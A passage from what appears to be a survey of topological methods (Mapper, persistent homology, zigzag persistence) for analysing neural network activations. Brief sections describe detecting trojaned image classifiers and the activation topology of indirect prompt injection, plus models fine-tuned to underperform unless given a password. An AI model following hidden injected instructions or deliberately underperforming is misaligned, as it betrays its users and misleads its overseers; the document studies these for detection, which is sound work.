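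Yan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning of small models should focus on the difficult distinctions between roles instead of treating all roles alike. If extra examples of the three roles in the "like" region helped BERT-Tiny more than the same number of randomly chosen examples, the graph would have been useful for choosing training data. Yan and colleagues did not run this test. A table of errors by word and role would probably have singled out "like" as well.

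### Images and captions in CLIP

Mapper graphs can also be compared using paired inputs, such as images and their captions, instead of identical ones. CLIP is trained on such pairs to give each image a vector close to that of its own caption. Yan and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from the MS COCO collection and chose the closest of the five captions for each. They then built one graph from the image vectors and another from the caption vectors. An image node and a caption node share an input when one contains a photograph and the other contains its caption.

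The lens was the distance between an image and its caption. Both graphs were chains with finer structure where that distance was small, and Yan and colleagues describe them as globally similar. Some of this similarity comes from the method. An image-caption pair has the same lens value in both graphs, so with the same cover, each slice contains the same pairs. Only the clustering within slices can make the graphs differ, so the local differences are more informative than the overall resemblance.

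TopoAlign found 24 matched regions. The paper lists 8 one-to-one, 5 fan-in, 6 fan-out and 3 vanishing patterns, and the other two are presumably crossings. In one crossing, the image vectors grouped photographs showing both a woman and a fire hydrant with photographs of women alone, while the caption vectors grouped them with photographs of hydrants alone. This suggests that CLIP's image encoder gives more weight to the person and its text encoder gives more weight to the hydrant.

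In a fan-in region, images of tennis players, indoor rooms, trains and dining tables formed distinct groups, but all their captions fell into a single group. In a fan-out region, one node of images of people and animals corresponded to separate caption groups about sitting on benches, playing video games, zebras, and cats with water. Yan and colleagues conclude that images and captions differ in how finely they divide the same scenes.

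The hydrant example would be easy to test without Mapper. If the interpretation is right, the nearest neighbours of an image of a woman with a hydrant should mostly be images of women, and the nearest neighbours of its caption should mostly be captions about hydrants. Repeating the test with other pairs of objects would show whether the difference is general or limited to a few photographs.

### Linking the layers with maps

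Zhou and colleagues' distance and TopoAlign both match graphs that were built separately. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) instead constructs the links between graphs along with the graphs themselves. A multilayer perceptron is a plain network in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.

The construction starts at the output and works backwards. The user chooses a cover $\mathcal{U}_{m+1}$ of the output values. For each set in it, the method finds all the points of the previous layer that the network sends into that set, and divides them into connected pieces. These pieces are the cover of the previous layer, and the method repeats the step until it reaches the input:

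$$\mathcal{U}_{i-1} = \{\text{connected pieces of } f_i^{-1}(U) : U \in \mathcal{U}_i\}$$

where $f_i$ is the function that layer $i$ computes. The pieces become nodes as in Mapper, but the method keeps the full nerve instead of stopping at edges. The result at each layer is a simplicial complex, $K_i$. In effect, the method applies Mapper to every layer with the rest of the network as the lens.

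Every piece at one layer comes from a single set at the next, so each node has exactly one successor. These successors define maps between the complexes, and the whole sequence is the simplicial tower:

$$K_0 \to K_1 \to \cdots \to K_{m+1}$$

An input's trajectory is its route through the tower. Once two trajectories meet in a node, they stay together in all later layers. The tower therefore cannot show a mixed group separating at a later layer, which is what most claims about branches describe. Zigzag persistence, a related method, relaxes this restriction by allowing links in both directions.

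The maps make it possible to follow individual loops and pieces. Paluzo-Hidalgo distinguishes layer persistence, which keeps the layer fixed and varies the distance at which points count as connected, from MLP persistence, which follows features from layer to layer. MLP persistence shows whether a loop survives or is replaced by another, which counting loops separately at each layer cannot show.

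Paluzo-Hidalgo also proves a stability theorem. If two families of output covers differ by at most $\eta$, as measured by interleaving, then the persistence diagrams they produce at any layer also differ by at most $\eta$. The theorem limits the effect of small changes to the output cover, but not the effect of using a different sample of inputs or retraining the network.

Computing the exact pieces is difficult or impossible because a layer's function generally has no inverse. Paluzo-Hidalgo therefore uses an approximation with a chosen distance $\varepsilon_i$ for each layer. The program links two points at a layer if they are within that distance, are also linked at the next layer, and fall in the same output set. Every link at one layer must then exist at the next, so for any network the number of separate pieces can only stay the same or fall with depth. A falling count in this approximation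 is therefore not evidence that the network simplifies its data.

The first experiment used two concentric circles, one for each class, and a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The network classified all the points correctly. Layer persistence showed two prominent loops at both the input and the hidden layer. MLP persistence, with distances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three layers, showed only one loop surviving into the hidden layer, while the other disappeared and a new one replaced it.

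The disappearance must come from the distances chosen, because the topology of the circles cannot have changed. The hidden layer stretches, tilts and bends the plane in three dimensions, and its sigmoid function never sends two different values to the same one. Both circles therefore remain closed loops unless the weights flatten the plane onto a line, which would have mixed the two classes. At the input, layer persistence showed one of the loops filling in at a distance of 0.45, below the 0.5 used for the comparison.

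In the second experiment, networks classified 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rate and contractions, each with 21 measurements, as normal or concerning. In a network with four hidden layers, all the changes in the tower occurred in the first three layers. Paluzo-Hidalgo inferred that the network was larger than necessary and trained another with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, which reached an accuracy of 0.96. In the smaller network, most of the separate pieces had merged into three by the hidden layer, and each of the two main trajectories contained almost only one class.

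The tower could be used in practice to find layers that a network can do without. But Paluzo-Hidalgo gives no accuracy for the larger network, so the effect of removing the layers is unknown, and a small network might have done well on 21 measurements anyway. A stronger test would use the tower to choose which layers to remove from several networks and compare the results with removing layers at random. The computation needed makes this difficult for large networks. Even for these recordings, the program had to thin out the data before computing the persistence diagrams.

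## Persistent homology of activations in classifiers

Persistent homology describes each layer with a set of numbers instead of a graph, so researchers can compare layers without judging graphs by eye. But the numbers alone do not show which inputs form a loop, so they are harder to interpret than a Mapper node filled with dog images.

### The corners of a square

The points (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1) are the corners of a square with sides of length 1. We connect any two points that are at most ε apart. When ε is 0, no points are connected, so there are four pieces. When ε reaches 1, the four sides appear, joining the points into one piece and forming a loop around an empty middle. When ε reaches √2, about 1.41, the two diagonals appear, the middle fills in and the loop disappears. Nothing changes at larger distances.

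The rule for filling in comes from the Vietoris–Rips complex. This shape contains an edge between any two points within ε of each other, a filled triangle for any three points that are all within ε of one another, a solid tetrahedron for any four, and so on. For a point cloud $X$ with distance $d$,

$$VR_\varepsilon(X) = \{\sigma \subseteq X : \sigma \neq \emptyset,\ d(x, y) \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } x, y \in \sigma\}$$

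Purvine and colleagues use this version. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, in *Topology of deep neural networks*, define it with 2ε in place of ε, so the same value of ε can mean different distances in different papers.

Betti numbers describe the shape at one distance. β0 is the number of pieces, β1 the number of loops and β2 the number of enclosed voids, such as the inside of a football. A computer finds them with linear algebra. Let $\partial_1$ be a matrix that records the two end points of every edge, $\partial_2$ a matrix that records the three sides of every triangle, and so on. The arithmetic is modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so a side that two triangles share cancels out. Then

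$$\beta_k = \text{nullity}(\partial_k) - \text{rank}(\partial_{k+1})$$

For loops, the first term counts the independent closed paths and the second counts how many of them the triangles fill. At ε = 1, the square has four edges and $\partial_1$ has rank 3, which leaves 4 − 3 = 1 closed path. No triangles fill it, so β1 = 1. At ε = √2, there are six edges and 6 − 3 = 3 independent closed paths, but the triangles fill all three, so β1 = 0.

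| Distance ε | Edges | Filled triangles | β0 | β1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to just below 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to just below √2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| √2 and above | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The persistence diagram plots each feature as a point whose horizontal coordinate is the distance at which the feature appears and whose vertical coordinate is the distance at which it disappears. For the square, three of the four pieces disappear at distance 1 by merging into another, which gives three points at (0, 1). The fourth piece never disappears. The loop gives a point at (1, 1.41).

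The height of a point above the diagonal is the feature's lifetime. Researchers usually treat short-lived features as noise and long-lived ones as part of the real shape. The square's loop lasts only 0.41, because four points are weak evidence of a ring. With 100 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at about 0.06 and lasts until about 1.75.

The main practical limit is the amount of computation required. A cloud of 1,000 points has about 166 million possible triangles and far more possible tetrahedra. Most studies therefore use a few hundred to a few thousand points per layer and compute homology only up to loops or voids.

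### Distances between diagrams

To compare two layers, researchers match the points of one diagram with those of the other and measure how far the points have to move. They can also match a point to the nearest spot on the diagonal, which treats that feature as noise. If a second square has sides of length 1.1, its pieces merge at 1.1 instead of 1, and the point for its loop moves from (1, 1.41) to (1.1, 1.56). The bottleneck distance is the largest shift in either coordinate under the best matching, here about 0.14. The Wasserstein distance adds up the shifts of all the points.

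Finding the best matching is slow for large diagrams. Purvine and colleagues used the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both diagrams onto lines through the origin at many angles, measures the distance between the projections on each line, and combines the results. On a line, the best matching pairs the points in order, so it is quick to find.

The two squares have the same shape, but the distance between their diagrams is not zero. The same would happen with two layers of a network if one produced the same arrangement of activations as the other, but 10% larger. Anyone who compares layers this way has to decide whether to rescale them first.

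### A Y and a straight line have the same diagram

The nine-point Y in the Mapper example has eight gaps between neighbouring points, two of length 1 and six of length √2. Its pieces merge at those distances, and no loop appears because every longer edge comes with a triangle that fills the loop it would otherwise create. Nine points along a straight line with the same eight gaps would have the same persistence diagram, and therefore the same Betti numbers at every distance, so standard persistent homology cannot detect the fork.

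*Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes Betti numbers as a coarse measure of similarity. Two shapes that can be stretched into each other always have the same Betti numbers, but shapes with the same Betti numbers can still differ. If a layer's activations form one piece with no loops, for example, their shape could be a ball, a line or a tree with ten branches.

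Loops may also be irrelevant to whether classes are separate. *HOLE* (2025), which presents a program for drawing the persistent homology of activations, counts only pieces. It argues that a loop describes the shape of a single class, such as whether its activations lie on a ring, and not whether that class is separate from the others.

### Nine discs in a holed disc

Naitzat and colleagues studied how a trained classifier changes the shape of each class. Nobody knows the true shape of a real-world class, such as the set of all cat photographs, so most of their experiments used artificial data of known shape.

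| Data set | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Discs | Nine discs (β0 = 9) | One large disc with nine holes around them (β0 = 1, β1 = 9) |
| Rings | Nine solid rings (β0 = 9, β1 = 9) | Nine more rings, each linked with one of the first (β0 = 9, β1 = 9) |
| Spheres | Nine hollow spheres (β0 = 9, β2 = 9) | A larger sphere around each and a ball inside each (β0 = 18, β2 = 9) |

No line or plane separates the two classes in any of these datasets. The networks had four to ten layers, and each was trained until it classified every training point correctly and misclassified only about 0.01% of new points. At least 30 networks of each design were trained to make sure the results did not depend on one lucky run.

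They linked each point to its nearest neighbours, 14 for the discs and 35 for the other two sets, and measured the distance between two points as the smallest number of links on a path between them. A layer can stretch one part of the cloud and shrink another, and counting links makes up for much of this. It also makes distances comparable between layers with different numbers of neurons.

They chose a number of neighbours and a scale that gave the correct Betti numbers for the input, and kept both settings for all later layers. At their scale of 2.5, points at most two steps apart count as connected. Because the scale was fixed, they didn't have to compute full persistence diagrams at every layer and could run more than 10,000 homology computations.

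In almost every case, the Betti numbers fell towards one piece per class with no loops or voids. They fell fastest in networks that used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and more slowly with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead. They fell slowest with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and sometimes rose from one layer to the next. The loops in the linked rings lasted through the most layers.

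The effect of width was less consistent. On the discs, networks with six neurons per layer simplified the data faster than those with 50, and a three-neuron layer in the middle caused a large drop. On the rings and spheres, networks with 15 and 50 neurons per layer hardly differed.

The main weakness is the fixed scale, since a scale that is right for the input may be wrong five layers later. If two discs move close together without touching, points in one will have nearest neighbours in the other, and the method will count them as one piece. A falling count can therefore mean that the network has merged the pieces or only moved them closer together.

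### Pulsars, banknotes and handwritten zeros

The same researchers then tested networks of ten layers, with ten neurons per layer, on four real datasets: handwritten digits from MNIST, radio signals from stars that may be pulsars, measurements of genuine and forged banknotes, and electric currents in faulty motors. The networks classified 95 to 98% of the test examples correctly. The researchers had no known shape to calibrate against, so they computed persistent homology at every layer.

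In the MNIST experiment, the task was to distinguish one digit from all the others. They first reduced each image from 784 pixel values to 50 numbers using PCA. These are the total Betti numbers, β0 + β1 + β2, for the digit 0:

| Activation function | Scale | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 145 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 340 | 16 | 1 |
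| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 6 | 1 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Naitzat and colleagues describe the reduction as unmistakable, which is true at the smallest scale. At scale 2.5 there is little left to simplify, and the tanh network's total falls from 6 to 1 at layer 3, rises to 14, and then falls to 4. At a third scale, 3.5, the total is already 1 at the input and changes only in the last layer of the tanh network, where it rises to 3.

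The 525 features at the input are probably one connected piece and 524 small loops and voids, rather than separate groups of zeros. The researchers' description suggests that they counted distance in steps here too. If so, points with no path between them never connect, and the number of pieces is the same at all three scales. Since the total at scale 3.5 is 1, there was only one piece at every scale. A finite sample in many dimensions will contain many small loops and voids by chance, and noise can also hide real loops. The first layer reduces the data from 50 dimensions to 10, which may remove many of the small loops and voids regardless of what the network has learned.

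In the banknote data, loops and voids disappeared with both activation functions, but the genuine notes ended up as one piece with ReLU and two with tanh. The pulsar and motor results followed the same pattern, with a faster decline toward the output for ReLU.

The paper's accounts of where the decline happens differ somewhat. Its list of findings places mostly geometric changes in the first layers and topological ones in the deeper layers, while its abstract describes a more even spread in deep networks. In the MNIST table, the largest single drop with ReLU is at the first layer.

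### Does a tanh network preserve topology?

Naitzat and colleagues attribute the gap between ReLU and tanh to ReLU's ability to map different inputs to the same output. ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero, so it can fold a shape or collapse part of it to a point. Tanh is a homeomorphism, meaning that it maps different inputs to different outputs and that both it and its inverse are continuous, so it cannot change Betti numbers. On this account, tanh networks change topology only because computers round numbers, which makes the tanh of a large input exactly 1.

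But a layer also multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and the argument works only if that step is one-to-one as well. In *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, Shahidullah (2022) states as a theorem that a layer is not a homeomorphism if its weight matrix is not invertible or its activation function is not one-to-one. For a layer that widens, such as from 2 neurons to 15, the matrix only needs to send different inputs to different outputs.

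A typical tanh network in the disc experiment has 2 inputs, nine layers of 15 neurons and a final layer of 2. The last weight matrix has 15 columns and 2 rows, so there are at least 13 independent directions in which a point can move without changing the output. The last layer can therefore merge points even without rounding. Whether it merges data points depends on where they lie, since a curved sheet in 15 dimensions can sometimes be flattened without overlap.

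Hajij and Istvan (2021), in *Topological Deep Learning*, prove that a narrowing layer can make it impossible for a network to separate two classes. They take a solid ball of radius 0.9 as one class and the surrounding shell, from radius 1 to 2, as the other. If the first layer has fewer neurons than the data have dimensions, some direction $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$. The line through the centre in that direction passes through both classes, and the layer sends the whole line to one point, so no later layer can separate the classes, whatever the activation function. They also trained a ReLU network on ring-shaped data and found that it collapsed the data partly through the linear step of a layer that narrowed from five neurons to two.

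The layers before the last one are a better test of the rounding explanation. A trained 15 × 15 matrix is almost always invertible, so in exact arithmetic the nine discs should stay separate until the final layer, but the measured counts fell earlier. Rounding can merge two points only if all 15 of their values round to the same numbers, which requires most neurons to be at the extremes of tanh or the points to be almost identical already. It seems more likely that the discs moved close enough for the neighbour links to join them. Counting how many different inputs produce exactly the same activation vector would settle the question.

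The explanation fits the MNIST network even less well, because its first layer narrows from 50 dimensions to 10. But the observation that ReLU simplifies faster does not depend on the explanation. In Shahidullah's own experiment, on a twisted ring-shaped surface in four dimensions, features also seemed to last longer with tanh, though Shahidullah describes the result as preliminary and the diagrams as noisy.

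### Do the counts really fall with depth?

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021), in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, repeated the disc experiment with 100 networks of 11 layers and reached a different conclusion. They tracked the loops of the holed disc using ordinary distances, and rescaled each layer so that its two most distant points were 1 apart. According to Ballester and colleagues, complexity rose through the early layers and fell only in the later ones. It also tended to rise during training.

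To measure complexity, they turn every point $(a, b)$ of the persistence diagram into a tent-shaped function that rises from zero at $a$, peaks halfway and returns to zero at $b$. Together the tents form a persistence landscape, and its norm is the complexity. If the loops have lifetimes $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$, the definition works out to

$$\|\lambda\|^2 = \frac{1}{12} \sum_i \ell_i^3$$

Doubling a loop's lifetime multiplies its contribution to the score by eight, so the score can rise without any new loops if the network enlarges existing holes relative to the whole point cloud. Both results could therefore be right. If a network first widens the holes and then closes them, the number of loops would stay steady or fall in its early layers while the score rises.

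Wheeler and colleagues also trained ten networks with seven layers on MNIST, and here complexity fell at first and rose in the last layers. This experiment used local homology, a variant that can detect branches. It treats everything outside a ball around the centre of the cloud as a single point. If a Y has its fork at the centre, its three arms meet at that point and form two loops, while a straight line forms one. In general, $m$ arms give $m - 1$ loops.

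In the last layers, the images of each digit seemed to lie along a separate line out from the origin, and Wheeler and colleagues attribute the features they measured to this pattern. Ten such lines would give nine loops. The rise in complexity would then be a sign that the network was separating the digits, as it was trained to do. The rise is weak evidence against the earlier study, because that study measured one class at a time and did not use local homology.

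In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Kosio Beshkov poses a stronger challenge by removing distances between activations from the calculation. A ReLU network acts as a linear map on each of many small regions of the input space. Beshkov's program searches for inputs in different regions that the network sends to exactly the same output, glues them together, and counts the pieces and holes of the glued data. This calculation gave the slower decline mentioned earlier, while the standard method gave a rapid decline on samples of the same size.

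In one of Beshkov's simpler examples, a network learned to bend a line into a curve whose ends came close together without touching. The standard method, persistent homology, wrongly detected a loop, but the gluing method did not.

The gluing method checks only regions that contain at least one data point, so it can miss places where the network merges inputs, which would make the number of pieces fall too slowly. It can also glue a data point to a location where no real input would occur. It works only for networks with ReLU-type functions and requires a great deal of computation for large networks. Still, the comparison makes it likely that much of the early decline in the original study came from pieces moving closer together.

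For classification, the distinction may not matter much. A network can label all nine discs correctly if they lie on the same side of a flat boundary, whether or not they have merged. Beshkov argues similarly, but adds that trained classifiers often squeeze each class towards a single point even when the task does not require it.

### Image classifiers and newer networks

Magai and Ayzenberg (2022), in *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning*, applied persistent homology to larger image classifiers. They ran CIFAR-10 images through four types of convolutional network, took batches of 300 images from one class at a time, and averaged the results over all ten classes. They criticised the earlier work for using a single fixed scale, and instead summed the lifetimes of all features of a given kind:

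$$E_\alpha^i = \sum_n \ell_n^{\,\alpha}$$

Here $i$ is 0 for pieces and 1 for loops. Training lowered these sums throughout the networks. They fell from the first blocks onward in ResNet, but only from around the middle in MobileNetV2 and SE-ResNet. Where a network simplifies its data therefore seems to depend on its design.

With $\alpha = 1$, the sum for pieces equals the length of the shortest tree connecting all the points. For the four corners of a unit square, it is 3, the length of three sides. Halving every activation would halve the sum without changing the shape. Magai and Ayzenberg gave every block the same number of outputs so that dimension would not affect the comparison, but this does not remove differences in scale. Their result is good evidence that the images of a class move closer together, but weaker evidence that the shape of the class becomes simpler.

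Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these methods to other kinds of network. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (Shaw, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that repeatedly adjust all their layers to reach an answer and can also run in reverse, from a class label to an example input. The team used the disc data again, with eight hidden layers and 30 networks per design. To measure how deep in the network the pieces merge, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by how much β0 dropped there. If β0 fell from 9 to 5 at layer 2 and from 5 to 1 at layer 6, the score would be 4.

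Smaller networks simplified earlier, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 between size and score. The predictive coding networks simplified on average 3.6 layers later than ordinary networks of the same size and accuracy. Designs that simplified later also produced more realistic inputs when run in reverse, with a correlation of −0.58 between score and error. This makes sense because a network that has merged two discs has less information about which one a point came from.

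However, the score uses the lowest β0 so far at each layer, so it does not reflect any rise in β0 and cannot be used to test the finding that complexity sometimes increases. On MNIST, Shaw and colleagues tried scales from 0.1 to 0.9 and concentrated on 0.2 and 0.3, because the data were too fragmented at smaller scales and fully connected at larger ones. The choice is sensible, but it means the simplification is visible only within a narrow range of scales.

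*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) followed the layers of a transformer during training and found little change with depth. At every layer and stage of training, pieces dominated the Betti numbers, loops were few and short-lived, and voids were almost absent. Pieces dominate partly because every point is its own piece at very small distances. The scarcity of loops is more informative, and suggests that the artificial data sets, with their elaborate holes, may not represent well what real networks process.

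Loops can still be useful as a rough measure of how complicated a layer is. *AdaBet* (2025) uses them to choose which layers of a trained network to retrain for a new task. In a test with VGG-16 and photographs of pets, ranking the layers by their number of loops (β1) gave a similar pattern to ranking them by the accuracy gained from retraining each layer alone. Counting DBSCAN clusters on a UMAP projection gave a similar but coarser ranking, so the loops may not be essential.

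### Distances between the layers of ResNet-18

Purvine and colleagues used persistence diagrams to compare layers directly. They took the patch with the longest activation vector from each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and computed one diagram per layer of ResNet-18. The sliced Wasserstein distances between the layers formed a grid-like pattern. Earlier researchers had found a similar grid with another similarity measure and attributed it to the network's shortcut connections.

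They then trained 100 copies of the network from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they made one list of its distances to every layer of that copy and another of its distances to every layer of a different copy. The correlation between the two lists averaged about 0.91, so the pattern of distances depends very little on the starting weights.

Differences in scale between layers may explain part of this agreement. Purvine and colleagues don't mention rescaling the layers, and the DBSCAN radius in their Mapper graphs of random patches roughly doubled from layer 15 to layer 16. If networks trained in the same way have similar scales at each layer, their distances will correlate even if the finer shapes differ. Repeating the test with every layer rescaled to the same typical distance would show how much of the 0.91 remains.

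A good measure should also react when a layer loses important information. To test this, they removed principal components from a layer's point cloud a few at a time and measured how far the diagram moved from the original. They compared this with the average distance between the same layer in different copies, since a smaller change could be due to the starting weights alone. The number of components they had to remove before the change exceeded that threshold depended heavily on the layer's depth, so they concluded that the measure fails the test. Centred kernel alignment, a widely used similarity measure, fails it too. They suspect that using only one patch per image is part of the reason.

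Purvine and colleagues overreach when they also take the agreement between copies as support for their Mapper graphs, which came from a single trained network. The clouds contained different patches from different images. A persistence diagram also does not record branches, so all 100 copies could have nearly the same diagrams even if their Mapper graphs branched in different places.

### Neurons as points

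In another group of studies, each point is a neuron instead of an input. Its coordinates are its activations on a fixed set of inputs, and the distance between two neurons is one minus the absolute value of their correlation. Neurons whose activations are perfectly correlated or anticorrelated are therefore at distance 0. The persistence diagram then describes how the whole network is organised, but cannot show how the network arranges its inputs.

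Ballester and colleagues review several uses of this approach. Corneanu and colleagues followed LeNet, a small convolutional network, during training. The distances at which loops and voids were most common rose at first, then fell when the network began to memorise its training data. The researchers proposed stopping training at that point. Later studies used the same kind of diagram to predict the gap between accuracy on the training data and on new data. This worked in controlled image tasks, but larger networks had too many neurons for a full computation, so the researchers had to use a sample of neurons.

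Zheng and colleagues used a similar method to find trojaned networks, which someone has secretly trained to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the input. They compared 70 normal copies of ResNet-18 with 70 trojaned ones, all trained on versions of MNIST. In the trojaned networks, pieces merged at smaller distances on average, so groups of neurons were more strongly correlated. Some loops also contained links between shallow and deep layers that did not occur in the normal networks. Classifiers trained on these features detected trojaned networks better than other leading methods at the time. Most of the layer-by-layer studies have not been tested this rigorously.

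## Persistent homology of activations in language models

A point cloud of language model activations can come from the tokens of a single sentence or from thousands of separate prompts, and the meaning of a loop in the cloud depends on which was used.

| Each point is | The cloud covers | What a loop would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The vector of one token | One text | The tokens of that text lie around a gap |
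| The vector of a prompt's last token | Hundreds or thousands of prompts | The prompts form a ring in which neighbours are similar |
| A vector for one written step | One reasoning trace | The reasoning leaves a topic and returns by another route |
| The average vector of one concept, such as Monday | A small set of concepts | The concepts form a cycle |

Studies of many prompts usually use the last token's vector because, in a decoder-only model, only that vector can depend on the entire prompt.

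### The tokens of one text

Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, compared transformers, the design behind GPT and Llama, with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. They built a separate cloud for each sentence and combined its Betti numbers into a score called perforation:

$$\phi = \beta_1 \log 2 + \beta_2 \log 3 + \beta_3 \log 5 + \cdots$$

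A sentence with three loops and one void has a score of $\phi = 3 \log 2 + \log 3$, or about 3.18. The score determines the original counts because $e^\phi = 2^3 \times 3 = 24$ has only one prime factorisation.

Fitz and colleagues trained LSTMs on English, German and Japanese text and measured perforation in the hidden layer on 2,000 sentences after each pass through the data. Perforation rose from near zero to the mid-teens, equivalent to about 20 loops per sentence, but stayed near zero in LSTMs trained on randomly drawn words. In Pythia, a transformer whose smallest version has 70 million parameters, perforation dropped early in training and then stayed below 2.

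They attribute the difference to the dense connections within transformer layers. A convolutional language model, which has sparser connections, scored between 3 and 6 in its middle layers. But the three models also differed in training data and other aspects of design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the connections. Training all three on the same text, with vectors of the same length, would be a better test.

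Hole counts can also depend on the length of the text. *TIPS* (2026), a study of ill-posed questions, builds each point cloud from the tokens of one question and points out that $T$ distinct tokens always give $T-1$ finite lifetimes for pieces. The number of these lifetimes therefore depends only on the length of the question, so any information about how the tokens are arranged has to come from the values of the lifetimes.

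*Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* traces a language model's response to the computer security log it relied on. The method computes persistence diagrams of the response tokens' vectors at every layer, with and without each log in the prompt, and attributes the response to the log whose removal changes the diagrams most. It identified the right logs with an average accuracy of over 97% across four models, and outperformed text similarity, token-level attribution and language models acting as judges. A more direct baseline would be the average distance that the vectors move when a log is removed. This requires no topology, because the response has the same tokens in both cases and their vectors can be compared one by one.

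### Following loops from layer to layer

Like MLP persistence, zigzag persistence follows individual loops through the network instead of counting them separately at each layer.

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, applied it to last-token vectors. At every layer, they linked each prompt to its four nearest neighbours and filled in triangles and tetrahedra as in a Vietoris–Rips complex. Ordinary persistent homology only ever adds links, but prompts can move apart between layers and lose theirs. Zigzag persistence therefore inserts an extra shape between each pair of layers, containing only what the two layers share:

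$$K_1 \supseteq K_1 \cap K_2 \subseteq K_2 \supseteq K_2 \cap K_3 \subseteq K_3 \cdots$$

Suppose prompts A, B, C and D form a loop at layer 1 through the links AB, BC, CD and DA, with no other prompts nearby. If layer 2 has only the same four links between these prompts, the loop continues. If layer 2 also links A to C, two triangles fill the loop and it ends. If layer 2 lacks the link AB, the shape shared by the two layers has no closed path, so the loop also ends.

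*Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that process images and text. It cites a theorem that every such sequence breaks down into intervals in only one way, so the list of first and last layers for the features is well defined.

Gardinazzi and colleagues studied Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia, in versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Their main results come from 16 batches of 500 prompts. For each pair of layers, they calculated the share of loops at one layer that survive without interruption to the other. They averaged these shares for each layer, weighting each share by $|\ell - \ell'|^\alpha$ for layers $\ell$ and $\ell'$. A positive $\alpha$ emphasises loops that survive across many layers, and a negative one emphasises short-lived loops.

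They describe four phases. In the early layers, many short-lived loops appear as prompts quickly change neighbours. Loops that appear in the middle layers are the most likely to last. The prompts then go through a long stretch of small adjustments, and in the last two or three layers they rearrange again as the model prepares its output. The pattern was similar for film reviews, general text, mathematics problems and computer code.

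Part of the evidence for a stable middle phase comes from the weighting. A middle layer is at most about 16 steps from any other layer, while the first layer is 31 steps from the last. With $\alpha = 2$, the average would therefore peak in the middle even if loops disappeared at the same rate throughout the network. A plain count of loops by starting layer and lifetime is better evidence. Loops that started in the second half of Llama 3 tended to last longer than earlier ones, although fewer layers remained.

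The individual loops probably have no meaning. If 500 prompts are each linked to four neighbours, there can be up to 2,000 links, but connecting all the prompts takes only 499. That leaves up to 1,501 independent loops before any are filled by triangles. Long-lived loops mainly indicate that prompts keep the same neighbours, which a researcher could measure directly as the share of each prompt's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next.

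### The layer-pruning test

To test whether the phases matter for performance, Gardinazzi and colleagues removed blocks of five adjacent layers and measured accuracy on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two answer choices per question. Removing early layers brought accuracy close to chance. Removing layers after the middle had little effect, but removing the last few caused another drop.

They then used the persistence of short-lived loops to choose which layers to prune, and compared the results with two existing methods that prune the layers that change the vectors least. All three methods removed the same number of layers, and the two existing methods removed the same layers as each other.

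| Model and test | Full model | Zigzag pruning | Similarity pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MMLU | 45.7% | 37.4% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 65.1% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 62.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| Mistral, HellaSwag | 62.8% | 36.7% | 34.5% |
| Pythia, HellaSwag | 49.7% | 31.4% | 35.0% |

MMLU tests general knowledge, and HellaSwag tests choosing a plausible continuation of a text. Zigzag pruning did better than the simpler methods in five of the 11 comparisons, worse in three and equally well in three, so it has no clear advantage. Accuracy also fell substantially. On HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, Mistral lost more than two thirds of its margin over chance.

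### Six models under attack

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) studied indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document the model reads. They used six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters: Mistral, Mixtral, two versions of Phi-3 and two of Llama 3. At each layer they examined, they drew 64 random samples of clean prompts and 64 of poisoned ones, each containing 4,096 prompts, and summarised each sample's persistence diagrams in 41 numbers.

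In the poisoned samples, pieces merged at larger distances, and there were fewer loops, which lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression, a slightly confusing name because the poisoned points lie farther apart. Merging distances were larger in all six models. The effect on the number of loops had no consistent direction in the largest Llama 3 and reversed at the last layer of the smaller Phi-3. The effect on loop lifetimes reversed at the last layer of Mixtral. The researchers report the same general pattern in two models they had fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

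A simple classifier trained on the topological features separated clean from poisoned samples perfectly in every model. This result is less impressive because each sample was a group of 4,096 prompts, which is easier to classify than a single prompt. In Mistral, a standard linear method classified single prompts from their raw activation vectors with 99.5% accuracy at the first layer and 100% at the other four layers tested. The classifier's test samples must also have shared many prompts with its training samples, because drawing 64 samples of 4,096 takes 262,144 prompts per class, about four times the size of the whole dataset.

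The most informative number at every layer was the average distance at which pieces merge, which mostly reflects the spacing between neighbouring points. The average distance to the nearest neighbour might separate the samples just as well. The statistics for loops were strongly correlated with those for pieces, so it is hard to tell whether the loops add information.

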